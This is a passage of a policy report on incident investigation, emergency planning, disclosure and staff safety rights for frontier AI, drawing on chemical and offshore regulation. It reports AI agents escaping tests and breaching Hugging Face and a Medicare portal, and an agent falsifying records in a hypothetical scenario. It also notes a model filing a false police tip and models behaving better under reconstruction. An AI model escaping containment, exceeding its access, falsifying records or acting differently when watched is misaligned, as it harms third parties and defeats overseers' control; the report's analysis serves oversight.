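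The bill's weakness is its narrow scope. Its reviews concern hacks that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, and it is unclear whether Hugging Face counts as either. A board limited to hacks would also have no reason to investigate a model that nearly helped someone make a pathogen. The narrow scope may help the bill pass, but it would exclude some of the accidents that legislators say they fear most.

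Other bills place the work inside a government department. U.S. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board under the Secretary of Commerce. Congress originally put the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, inside the Department of Transportation, but later made it fully independent so that it could judge the department's rules. The Commerce Department would face a similar conflict of interest because it promotes American technology abroad as well as overseeing AI.

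Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give companies seven days to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department, and give the department 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious, according to the news site PYMNTS. The department could investigate, issue subpoenas and impose penalties of up to $2 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. These powers would give companies a strong reason to report, but an engineer would be talking to the agency that might fine their employer. Congress could adopt Moran's reporting duty and still leave the investigation to a board like Markey's.

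In November, members of both parties proposed another option, a cyber and AI review board. DiMolfetta reports that lawmakers also want safeguards for the federal government's own AI agents (*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026). The following day, 26 House members launched a caucus on AI safety and cited the Hugging Face breach as a reason. Seven were Republicans, which Smalley considers notable because the White House opposes regulating AI (*Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026).

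White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* reports that some members at a House hearing on 2 December suggested current legislation might already be adequate. Johnson's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) reports Republican complaints that federal agencies were not enforcing existing laws. Better enforcement would help if a company had knowingly broken the law, but the main federal hacking statute punishes intentional access, and OpenAI maintains that its agents were only trying to finish a test. A prosecutor might conclude that nobody had committed a crime and close the case without explaining what went wrong.

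### Secrets, lawsuits and staff

Developers have good reason to worry about sharing information with investigators, because their training methods are valuable to competitors and a full account of a break-in could help the next attacker. The board could work on the developer's own computers to avoid creating another copy of the weights that could be stolen, and could withhold details of a software flaw until its maker had repaired it. The board should make the final decision on what to leave out of its report. Embedded assessors lack that power because their access depends on the company's consent.

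Lawsuits are a harder problem, because a company that expects its customers to sue will let its lawyers decide what its engineers may tell an investigator. American law therefore keeps the CSB's conclusions out of suits for damages, and AIChE/CCPS would also protect companies from private claims over information that emerged only through the board's work. Moran's bill offers narrower protection. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, materials that a developer creates only to prepare its report could not be used against it in court.

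Protection that is too broad could harm victims. Hugging Face should not lose the ability to recover its costs because OpenAI showed the evidence to a board first. The narrower protection avoids this, because the original logs would exist whether or not OpenAI wrote a report, and Hugging Face could still demand them through the courts. A safe harbour should cover what a company admits promptly, and should lapse if the company hid an incident or ignored the board's earlier warning about the same fault.

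Finding investigators may be easier than it looks. METR's October assessment of Anthropic took about 28 weeks of one person's work. If an accident investigation took as long, six people could complete about ten a year, more than the CSB's average. However, some investigations would take far longer, and a public board cannot match AI companies' salaries. AIChE/CCPS recommends borrowing specialists from universities, national laboratories and other agencies for particular cases. A board could also borrow experts from rival developers, but it would have to disclose the conflict of interest and keep them away from commercially valuable material.

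### Can anyone rerun the accident?

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent with the same instructions may behave well the next time. The websites it visited may also have changed. A developer could therefore argue that the investigator's explanation is only a guess.

The investigator can check whether a failure recurs by rerunning the events many times. If a failure happens once in 1,000 runs, 3,000 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Those runs would cost about $500,000 at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on AISI's test network. This is nearly 4% of the CSB's yearly budget, so the developer should have to provide the computing.

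Changing one condition at a time can then show what contributed to the failure. Suppose the water company's agent falsifies 20 records in 1,000 runs when the database is offline, and two in 1,000 when it is working. The outage made false records about ten times as likely, though some occurred without it. Chemical investigators rarely get evidence this direct, because they cannot repeat a refinery explosion under different conditions.

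Reconstructing an incident requires the original model, and a sealed copy of its surroundings if the agent is dangerous. The reconstruction also fails if the model recognises it and behaves better than it did originally. The investigator may then have to publish two or three possible causes with an estimate of how likely each one is. Such findings can still be enough to act on. After the Flixborough explosion, companies learned to review modifications before making them, even though engineers never agreed on what had raised the pressure in the plant.

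## Do emergency plans and public information duties carry over to AI?

People can often limit the damage from an accident while it is still happening. Around a chemical site, they can do this because officials and the company have decided in advance who raises the alarm, who takes charge and what the neighbours should do. Much of this planning would work for AI, except the parts that depend on location.

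### Planning for a leak that crosses the fence

The off-site plan for the chlorine site starts from the company's accident scenarios. The company tells the local authority how far a cloud from a broken hose could drift and how soon it could reach the nearest street. The authority then works out with the police, the fire service and hospitals which roads to close and where to take casualties. Under the European Union's Seveso III Directive, local people must have an early chance to comment on the plan, and the authority must review and test it at least every three years.

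The European Union's *Data and information to be included in the emergency plans* (2020), an annex to the directive, first requires plans to list the names or positions of the people who may start emergency procedures. The company must also arrange to warn the authority early, decide in advance what the first warning will contain, and send more details as it learns them, so it reports a leak before it knows the cause. The plan takes effect in a major accident, or sooner if an uncontrolled event could reasonably lead to one.

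British regulators mark out a public information zone around the site. The company gives everyone in the zone instructions, such as to go indoors and close the windows.

Other information must be permanently available online. For every covered site, the European Union's *Items of information to the public* includes the operator's name, the site's address and the date of the last official inspection. For upper-tier sites, the European Union also requires a summary of the main accident scenarios and the measures to control them.

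In the United States, these duties date from the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, which Congress passed after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Local committees of officials, emergency services, companies and residents write the emergency plans. Companies report which hazardous chemicals they store, and the public can ask to see the reports. The Act also created the Toxics Release Inventory, a yearly public record of how many pounds of each listed chemical a plant releases.

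### What to do without a map

The zone, the siren and the advice to shelter or evacuate depend on geography. They work because gas spreads from a known point at a speed engineers can estimate. An AI agent can reach a server in another country as quickly as one in the next room.

The closest substitute for the zone is a list of the organisations that host a model, buy it or connect it to their systems. A message to their security staff would replace the siren and might advise them to cancel the agent's passwords. But an agent can also reach organisations that have no relationship with its developer, so each country would need a contact point that can warn everyone else.

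Agreed scenarios, named contacts, drills, alert levels and the authority to shut something down do not depend on geography. China has already written some of them into AI guidance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes official guidelines from September 2025 that sort AI incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. The guidelines follow the four phases of Chinese emergency planning: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

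Zhang and colleagues compare companies' frontier safety frameworks with these phases and find that the frameworks fit the first two. They liken their interest to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. An off-site plan is like a fire escape, so a regulator that has read a developer's framework still needs an off-site plan. They also note that China's current AI rules mainly address harmful content and security, not catastrophes.

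The EU's Code of Practice could supply some of the scenarios for emergency plans. Signatories define at least one tier of risk that current models have not reached and estimate when a model will reach it, which gives authorities time to prepare. For an AI-assisted pathogen, authorities could largely rely on existing pandemic plans, since an outbreak has a location. A developer that noticed a dangerous user would mainly need to know which health official to call.

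### An exercise with one agent in four countries

Suppose a Californian developer is testing an agent late on a Friday. The agent escapes the test environment and starts running code on a cloud company's servers in Finland. From there it enters the systems of a German hospital and the English water company.

In the first few minutes, a monitor alerts the engineer on call, who needs to know whether they may stop the test without asking anyone. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, issued in October 2026 by three American federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, advises developers to settle their responses to defined scenarios beforehand and to build ways of terminating an agent quickly. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for advanced AI.) If the agent still relies on a model running on the developer's computers, the engineer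 can stop it in all four countries at once. But if it has copied the model's weights to Finland, or switched to an open-weight model there, stopping the test will not stop the agent there.

An hour later, the developer knows that something is running in Finland. California's SB 53 does not require a report at this stage, because nobody has been hurt or is in imminent danger. The federal guidance's practices for contacting affected parties, the government and the public are voluntary. The White House has told developers to report incidents, and in October its AI task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the reporting process, according to Hoefer. For now, the developer has to find the cloud company's phone number, because that company can shut down the servers and keep copies of the disks as evidence.

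By the sixth hour, the hospital's booking system has failed. The hospital can disconnect the system but does not know that an AI agent caused the failure. Several reporting deadlines may now apply.

| Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer under Californian law | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority if the danger is imminent | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
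| Large frontier developer under New York law | State office | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Developer that signed the EU's Code | AI Office | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; five for a serious cybersecurity breach | Voluntary code |
| Hospital or cloud company under EU cybersecurity law | National authority | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller report within 72 | In force |
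| American critical infrastructure company | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | 72 hours; 24 for a ransom payment | Not yet in force |

The last row would matter if the agent reached an American power company. Congress passed the law behind the cyber incident reporting rule in 2022 (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026), but the rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

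After a day, German officials may have a report of a failed booking system, and Finnish officials may have one of strange activity on rented servers. Only the developer can easily see that both reports concern the same event. The water company may not have heard from anyone, and its engineers may be relying on maintenance records that the agent has altered.

Each organisation can cut off its own systems, but no authority can order all of them to do so. An American agency, for example, cannot order a Finnish company to shut down a server. Countries could agree beforehand on a contact in each capital who can be reached at weekends, and on an alert level at which every host isolates the agent before investigating. They would also have to list exceptions, because a sudden shutdown could harm a hospital that depends on the same model for urgent work.

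Chemical law requires a modest form of this cooperation. Under the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), if a government decides that a site near a border needs no off-site plan because an accident could not spread beyond the site, it must explain that decision to the neighbouring country. A similar rule for a widely used AI model would require an explanation to almost every country.

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a larger role for an American agency. Developers would write a case that a model does not threaten national security, and would have 24 hours to report any event that weakened a claim in it. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment. Because this trigger does not depend on harm, the first alert on Friday night might qualify. However, the proposal covers only models that are already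 available to the public, so it would not apply to the agent in the exercise. Nor would it have applied to this year's breaches of Hugging Face and the Australian government, which involved internal models.

A drill would expose many of these gaps cheaply. In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, has a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system that fails in a high-stakes setting. That is a good start for one organisation, but the Friday-night exercise needs several companies and governments to take part. They would first have to agree on who does what. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

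### The Medicare email

An incident in Australia tested these arrangements in 2026. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual public safeguards, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

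OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the message about 36 hours after it was sent. The Prime Minister's office and the country's main cybersecurity coordinators did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

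It took about 54 days to detect the problem, another 29 to write to the agency, and nine more for the notice to reach the top of government. Under a deadline of 72 hours from discovery, Services Australia would have been told by 15 August, almost four weeks sooner. Only better monitoring could have shortened the first 54 days. A plan with named contacts would have addressed the final nine-day delay, and one test email would have shown how often anyone checked the inbox.

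*OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating so it could give agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The chemical rule about sending a first warning and adding details later addresses this mistake. OpenAI also treated the matter much as an outside researcher would treat a newly discovered software flaw, although its own agent had already used the flaw to get in.

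The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or kept a way back in. The agent may not have hacked anything. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found from archived versions of the site that its own code directed visitors to an address that required no login. At the time, neither side had released the agent's logs. But if the portal was badly configured, Services Australia had even more reason to know in August, because anyone else could have found the same opening in the meantime.

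### When the warning helps the attacker

Telling the public too early can also do harm, for example when researchers find a critical flaw in software that runs millions of websites and word leaks before a fix is ready.

A siren can warn everybody at once about a chlorine release because the warning doesn't make the gas more dangerous, but attackers can use news of a software flaw to work out where to look. AI shortens the time they need to turn a hint into a working attack, so leaking such news is more dangerous than it was a few years ago.

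A leak might help some careful website owners protect themselves early, but until a fix is available, they can only restrict their services or stay exposed.

An AI emergency plan therefore needs to set the order in which people are told about an incident. The developer should tell the owner of an affected system immediately, even if it knows little. It should then tell the software's maintainers and the national cybersecurity agency, which can prepare a fix or a temporary defence. The public should hear once there is something useful they can do, or sooner if attackers already know about the problem. Someone must also set a deadline for telling the public whether or not the problem is fixed, because a company could otherwise use the lack of a fix as an excuse to hide an embarrassing incident.

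### Does publicity work on a company without neighbours?

Public information about a chemical site helps residents protect themselves, and it may also push the company to behave better. The first purpose mostly doesn't carry over to AI. A resident can close the windows against chlorine, but a hospital patient can do little about an AI agent in the booking system. The hospital's technical staff can act, so the detailed information should go to them.

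The second purpose may not depend on neighbours. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies listed in the first Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day it came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies with the largest falls in share price later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. House prices responded much less. Bui and Mayer (2003) found almost no effect in Massachusetts when nearby plants reported lower emissions. Investors and journalists, who did not have to live near a plant, seem to have put more pressure on companies than home buyers did.

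The Medicare breach fits this pattern. Few Australians could have known whether the agent had touched anything that concerned them, yet publicity brought an apology from OpenAI and a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. OpenAI's chief strategy officer answered for the breach at the hearing, and the company admitted that it had handled the breach badly (The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026)). The episode also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. But this breach had an obvious victim and angered the government, and a weak safeguard that has not yet failed attracts much less attention.

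The American inventory made companies easy to compare because it listed the pounds of chemicals each plant released, under the company's name. But companies estimated their own releases, and the figures covered routine pollution more than disaster risk. AI developers publish long safety documents with no common unit, so an investor cannot use them to tell which company is more careful. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly summaries of critical safety incidents, but the law requires it to combine the reports and remove the names. Removing the names may encourage candour, but it also means the summaries will not embarrass any particular company.

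In 1999, Congress restricted access to chemical companies' worst-case accident scenarios because it feared that terrorists would use them. An AI developer's scenarios could be just as useful to an attacker, so emergency planners should see the details and the public should see a summary. Regulators could still require every developer to publish a few comparable facts under its own name, such as the date of its last outside assessment and how long after discovering each incident it notified the victims. OpenAI would have had to report about 29 days for the Medicare breach.

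## Can AI company staff act as safety representatives?

The people who work with a safeguard may know it is weak months before it fails and the public hears about it. The *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. Workers on British offshore platforms can press such warnings formally through the safety representatives they elect to look for danger. The law sets out what these representatives may see and whom they may tell.

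### Elected representatives offshore

*The Offshore Installations (Safety Representatives and Safety Committees) Regulations 1989* took effect the year after the Piper Alpha fire. According to Step Change in Safety's *The SI971 Elected Safety Representative*, the workforce is divided into constituencies of no more than 40 people, such as the drilling crew, each with at least one representative. Everyone in a constituency can vote, whether or not they belong to a union, whereas onshore in Britain, unions usually appoint safety representatives.

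Representatives can investigate hazards and complaints, inspect the platform and examine the scene of an accident. A 1992 schedule, *Amendments to the Offshore Installations Representatives and Safety Committees 1989*, entitles them to a written summary of the safety case, and they can ask to see the case itself. The operator must consult them when it prepares or revises the case, and must describe in the case how it did so. On the gas platform from the earlier example, a representative might point out that contractors keep scaffolding in the corridor to the living quarters, which a drill announced in advance might never reveal.

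Employers must pay for representatives' training and give them paid time for the work. Representatives can also contact HSE directly. A representative who is dismissed for doing the job has seven days to ask an employment tribunal to keep their pay going until the full hearing, which it can do if their case looks likely to succeed. But the platform's manager can still reject a representative's advice.

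HSE carried out 41 inspections, covering 25 duty holders, to check whether companies were following these rules. Most were, according to SHP's *HSE encouraged by offshore safety-rep findings* (2011).

Norway's Working Environment Act goes further by letting an elected safety delegate halt work if employees' lives or health are in immediate danger and nobody can quickly remove the danger another way. The work stays halted until the regulator decides whether it may continue. The delegate is not liable for the employer's losses.

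People often treat these powers as versions of whistleblowing, but they apply at different times.

| Role | When it applies | What the person can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower | After someone has seen a danger or a breach | Report it, with legal protection against reprisal | May have to prove the reprisal in court, after losing the job |
| Safety representative | All the time | Inspect, read documents, be consulted, speak to the regulator | Managers can reject the advice |
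| Worker with power to stop a task | While the danger is present | Halt the work | Has to recognise the danger in time |

The weakness in the last row contributed to the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, which killed 11 people. Everyone on the rig had authority to stop work, but the crew misread a failed pressure test as a success and carried on.

### Does representation make work safer?

Most of the evidence concerns ordinary injuries. Reilly, Paci and Holl (1995), in *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries*, used a 1990 survey of British manufacturing workplaces. They estimated about 11 injuries a year per 1,000 workers where managers alone decided on safety, and about five where unions chose all the workers' members of a joint committee. But Fenn and Ashby (2004), using the next survey, from 1998, found that workplaces with safety committees and more union members reported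 more injuries.

Either result could mislead, because workers with a representative may report injuries that others keep quiet about, and dangerous workplaces may be more likely to set up committees. *Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) reduced the reporting problem by looking at deaths and serious injuries, which are hard to hide. In American underground coal mines between 1993 and 2010, unionised mines had between an eighth and a third fewer serious injuries than non-union mines, and between 30% and 80% fewer deaths. The mines also differed in many other ways, though Morantz adjusted for several of them, and a union does much more than elect safety representatives.

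Nobody has shown that representatives prevent major accidents, which are too rare for this kind of comparison. The Texas City refinery had a unionised workforce, and workers had reported faulty instruments on the tower before managers allowed the fatal start-up. Representatives can bring such reports to managers' attention, but these managers already had them. Giving representatives the power to stop the start-up might have made more difference. Those who died were all contractors, who had even less say than the refinery's own workers.

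### What AI law protects

Current AI laws give staff only the role of whistleblower. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing covered employees for reporting certain dangers to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager. The employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken the Act or that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger to the public.

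A covered employee is someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This leaves out, for example, a designer who happens to see an alarming test result. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments to the bill for narrowing who qualifies. Other employees can still use an older Californian statute, which LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) describes as protecting reports of any breach of federal, state or local law. But many of the risks that worry AI researchers don't involve breaking any law.

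The most useful part of SB 53 may be its internal reporting channel. Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously, update them monthly on the company's response, and send summaries to officers and directors every quarter, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Directors who receive these summaries cannot easily claim ignorance of the reports. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also credits the Act with making companies tell employees their rights.

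| Law or proposal | Whom it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, former staff, shareholders and others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act |
| Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 | Workers, including many agency staff | Danger to anyone's health or safety, or a breach of the law |
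| Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees; a version attached to a defence bill adds contractors | Substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a breach of the law |

The European directive covers only breaches, but the AI Act requires suppliers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee could report a dangerously weak safeguard as a breach. In California, developers set their own thresholds. If a company follows a threshold that an employee thinks is reckless, the employee has no breach to report and has to argue that the danger amounts to a catastrophic risk as California's law defines it.

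British whistleblowing law already protects workers who report a danger, even if no law has been broken. Workers qualify for protection most easily when they report to their employer. Outside the company, they qualify more easily by reporting to an official body on a government list than by going to the press, though they must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true. Britain has no AI regulator to put on that list. Ministers could add the AI Security Institute, which would at least give staff an outside body that understands their reports. Members of both Houses of Parliament have also proposed an Office of the Whistleblower to set standards and protect people who report.

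Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the US Senate in May 2025. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules in June 2026 as an amendment to the yearly defence bill. They consider the proposal the strongest yet but identify three gaps. It makes secrecy agreements unenforceable against whistleblowers but does not punish companies for imposing them, and these agreements still deter people who don't know they are void. It does not cover unpaid outside testers. It is also unclear whether the amendment would stop a company from taking back an employee's shares.

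The last gap matters because shares make up much of AI researchers' pay. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali and colleagues propose amending the bill with one sentence that names the loss of shares as a form of retaliation.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

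In early October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager.

OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and called the dismissals a response to a "breach of trust". Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI did not publish details, but Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that it told Fortune it had found a pattern of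 misconduct.

The three give different accounts of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak says the company told him, verbally and not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He responds that talking to METR was his job. Wang says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company gave her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the company to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

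In a joint letter, they deny leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They also say the dismissals have made colleagues afraid to speak. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify cutting METR's access, but it kept METR as an assessor in November.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right when a dismissal is disputed. A company that holds dangerous capabilities and valuable secrets must be able to dismiss people who mishandle them, and it may have sound evidence that it can't fully publish. The remaining staff can't see that evidence either, so even a justified dismissal may discourage them from raising safety concerns.

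SB 53 might not help the three people OpenAI dismissed much. It protects reports to officials and to responsible people inside the company, and METR is neither. The three would have to show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal. If they did, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Standing rights would have left less room for this dispute. Written terms could list what a representative may give an outside assessor, and a regulator could settle doubtful cases before the representative shared anything. Such terms would protect the company's secrets as well as the employee. They would not have covered some of the allegations here, such as the one about the executive's email.

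### How AI staff differ from an offshore crew

An offshore safety representative sleeps on the platform and may die with everyone else if the safety case is wrong, so they have a strong reason to read it closely. An AI researcher would be no more exposed than anyone else to a pathogen that a model helped to create, and less exposed than a German hospital patient to harm from an agent in the hospital's booking system.

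Researchers also have a financial reason to keep quiet. An employee with $2 million in company shares would lose $100,000 if raising a concern led to a three-month delay that cut the shares' value by 5%. Some people speak up anyway. Kokotajlo was one of 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed an open letter in 2024 asking companies to allow "a culture of open criticism", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly warned about the race to build self-improving AI. He was due to testify to New York City's council the next month, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). But people who resign can no longer see what happens inside the company, which is a reason to give rights to those who stay.

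Few AI researchers belong to a union, but this matters less under the offshore scheme because workers elect their representatives. With constituencies of 40, a developer with 1,200 people who train, test and run models would have at least 30 representatives. If each spent one day a week on the role, their combined time would equal that of six full-time people, the size of METR's team at Anthropic.

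Secrecy is a harder problem, though mainly outside the company. Most of the 30 would already work with confidential models, so showing them a safety case would add little risk, but wider access would make them more attractive to spies. Onshore safety law in Britain lets an employer withhold information if disclosing it would seriously damage the business for reasons unrelated to safety. An AI law could copy that exception for training methods, but an official would have to check how companies used it, because almost any document about a model could reveal something to a competitor.

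AI agents are doing more and more of the work at AI companies, a change with no offshore parallel. A representative on a platform learns about problems by talking to the night shift. If agents ran the night shift, the representative would have to read their logs. Six full-time representatives reading 50 agent runs a day each would get through about 66,000 a year, less than 1% of 10 million runs. Representatives would therefore need access to the monitoring system's alerts and to a random sample of runs that raised no alerts.

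AI agents could pass concerns to a representative, but it would be unwise to let them contact the authorities directly. They could make false reports, as a Claude model did when it gave Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

### Which rights could AI staff still have?

Safety representatives' right to see and comment on the safety case would transfer to AI companies with little change. The developer would give representatives a draft before a release or wide internal use, and the final version would record their comments and the developer's reasons for any disagreement. If several representatives doubted the monitoring, for example, the regulator would know to examine it first.

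Letting representatives speak privately to the regulator matters more in AI than offshore, because officials overseeing AI have fewer ways to find things out for themselves. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators full details of its incidents. It says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, compared with the 19 cases OpenAI had published by mid-October, though the two figures may count different things. These are one side's allegations, but an investigator could have asked a representative what the 80-plus cases were, provided that the law overrode the representative's secrecy agreement.

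The power to stop work needs rewriting, because Norway's rule protects employees and an escaped AI agent threatens other people. One starting point is *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a British case about a chef who refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat. An appeal tribunal held that the protection for workers who act against serious and imminent danger also covers danger to the public.

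An AI version of this right could let the engineer on call, or any representative, halt a test or an internal agent that appears to have reached an outside system. The right alone would not have been enough before the Hugging Face breach, because the staff on call chose to let the test continue. It would have to come with better training or a rule that made stopping the default.

Companies will object to the cost, since halting a training run on 16,000 chips for two days would cost about $1.5 million at $2 an hour for each chip. An employee could also use the power in bad faith or out of excessive caution. The law could start with small tests, which cost much less to halt. It could require a regulator or an independent manager to review every halt within a day, and let the company discipline an employee for a halt only if they acted dishonestly. The power should not extend to models that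 customers already use, because a hospital could depend on one. For those models, the representative could demand an urgent decision from a senior manager and send the regulator a copy of the demand.

None of these rights gives a say to the people an AI accident would harm most. Staff representatives can tell a regulator what they know, but the regulator still has to decide on behalf of the public how much risk is acceptable.

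## What regimes have been proposed for AI, and can one be built before a disaster?

Staff can warn a regulator only if one exists with the power to act. No statute in Britain or the United States yet makes anyone responsible for keeping dangerous frontier models off the market. Researchers have proposed such a regulator since 2023, and by December 2026 members of the US Congress had drafted three bills to create one. Chemical and offshore laws mostly followed disasters, which has encouraged a belief that strong AI laws will have to wait for one too.

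### Early proposals

Anderljung and colleagues' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed three building blocks: a process for writing safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials can see what developers are doing, and a way to enforce the standards. For enforcement, an authority might punish breaches, or developers might need a licence before releasing a frontier model. The paper pointed to existing licensed industries such as aviation, power generation, medicines and banking.

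In the same year, OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency inspects nuclear material under agreements with governments, but it doesn't license reactors. An AI version would therefore check national regimes but could not replace them.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) drew more widely, taking lessons from medicines, food, finance, transport and energy, including nuclear power, while accepting that AI has no perfect analogue. The institute argued that many AI risks come from how a particular system works in use, not from the underlying model's capabilities. That is a good reason to regulate how hospitals and banks use AI, but such regulation would not deal with an agent that escapes from a developer's own test.

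*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mostly with broad principles, having regulators and third parties closely watch how developers apply them, and urgently building up the regulators' expertise. More specific rules would follow as knowledge improved. This is close to the goal-setting approach of British offshore law. California's SB 53 has the flexibility the paper recommends but little of the close supervision.

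### The proposals of 2026

Recent proposals are more specific about who would inspect developers. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American plan, would have federal agencies publish a scale of AI hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The scale is modelled on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and on laboratory biosafety levels. Federal examiners, modelled on those in banking and nuclear power, would work inside the leading companies.

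The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold. An AI version would need something to count, and would have the same problem as a compute threshold. Biosafety levels depend on experts' judgement of an organism, including how it spreads and whether a treatment exists. Experts could judge a model's capabilities similarly, but would have to do so again whenever the developer changed the model.

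*Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The committee notes that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, or that a company will act when the institute disagrees with its safety assessment. Among other measures, the committee suggests a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. This would be the nearest AI equivalent to COMAH's duty to take all measures necessary, a duty that SB 53 doesn't impose.

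*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three American bills. All would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The strongest is the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally, and could limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

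Anthropic has also circulated a draft AI safety bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill would rely on independent evaluators, whom developers could pay as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

| Proposal | Model industry | Who must comply | What they must show | Who decides | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
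| Anderljung and colleagues | Aviation, power, medicines, banking | Frontier developers | Compliance with safety standards | A supervisory authority | Possible, through licences |
| Schuett and colleagues | No single industry | Frontier developers | How their methods satisfy broad principles | Regulator, with third parties | Depends on the law that adopts the approach |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Nuclear power, biosafety, banking, weapons | Developers of the most advanced models | Safeguards that match the hazard level | Federal agencies and examiners | Not specified |
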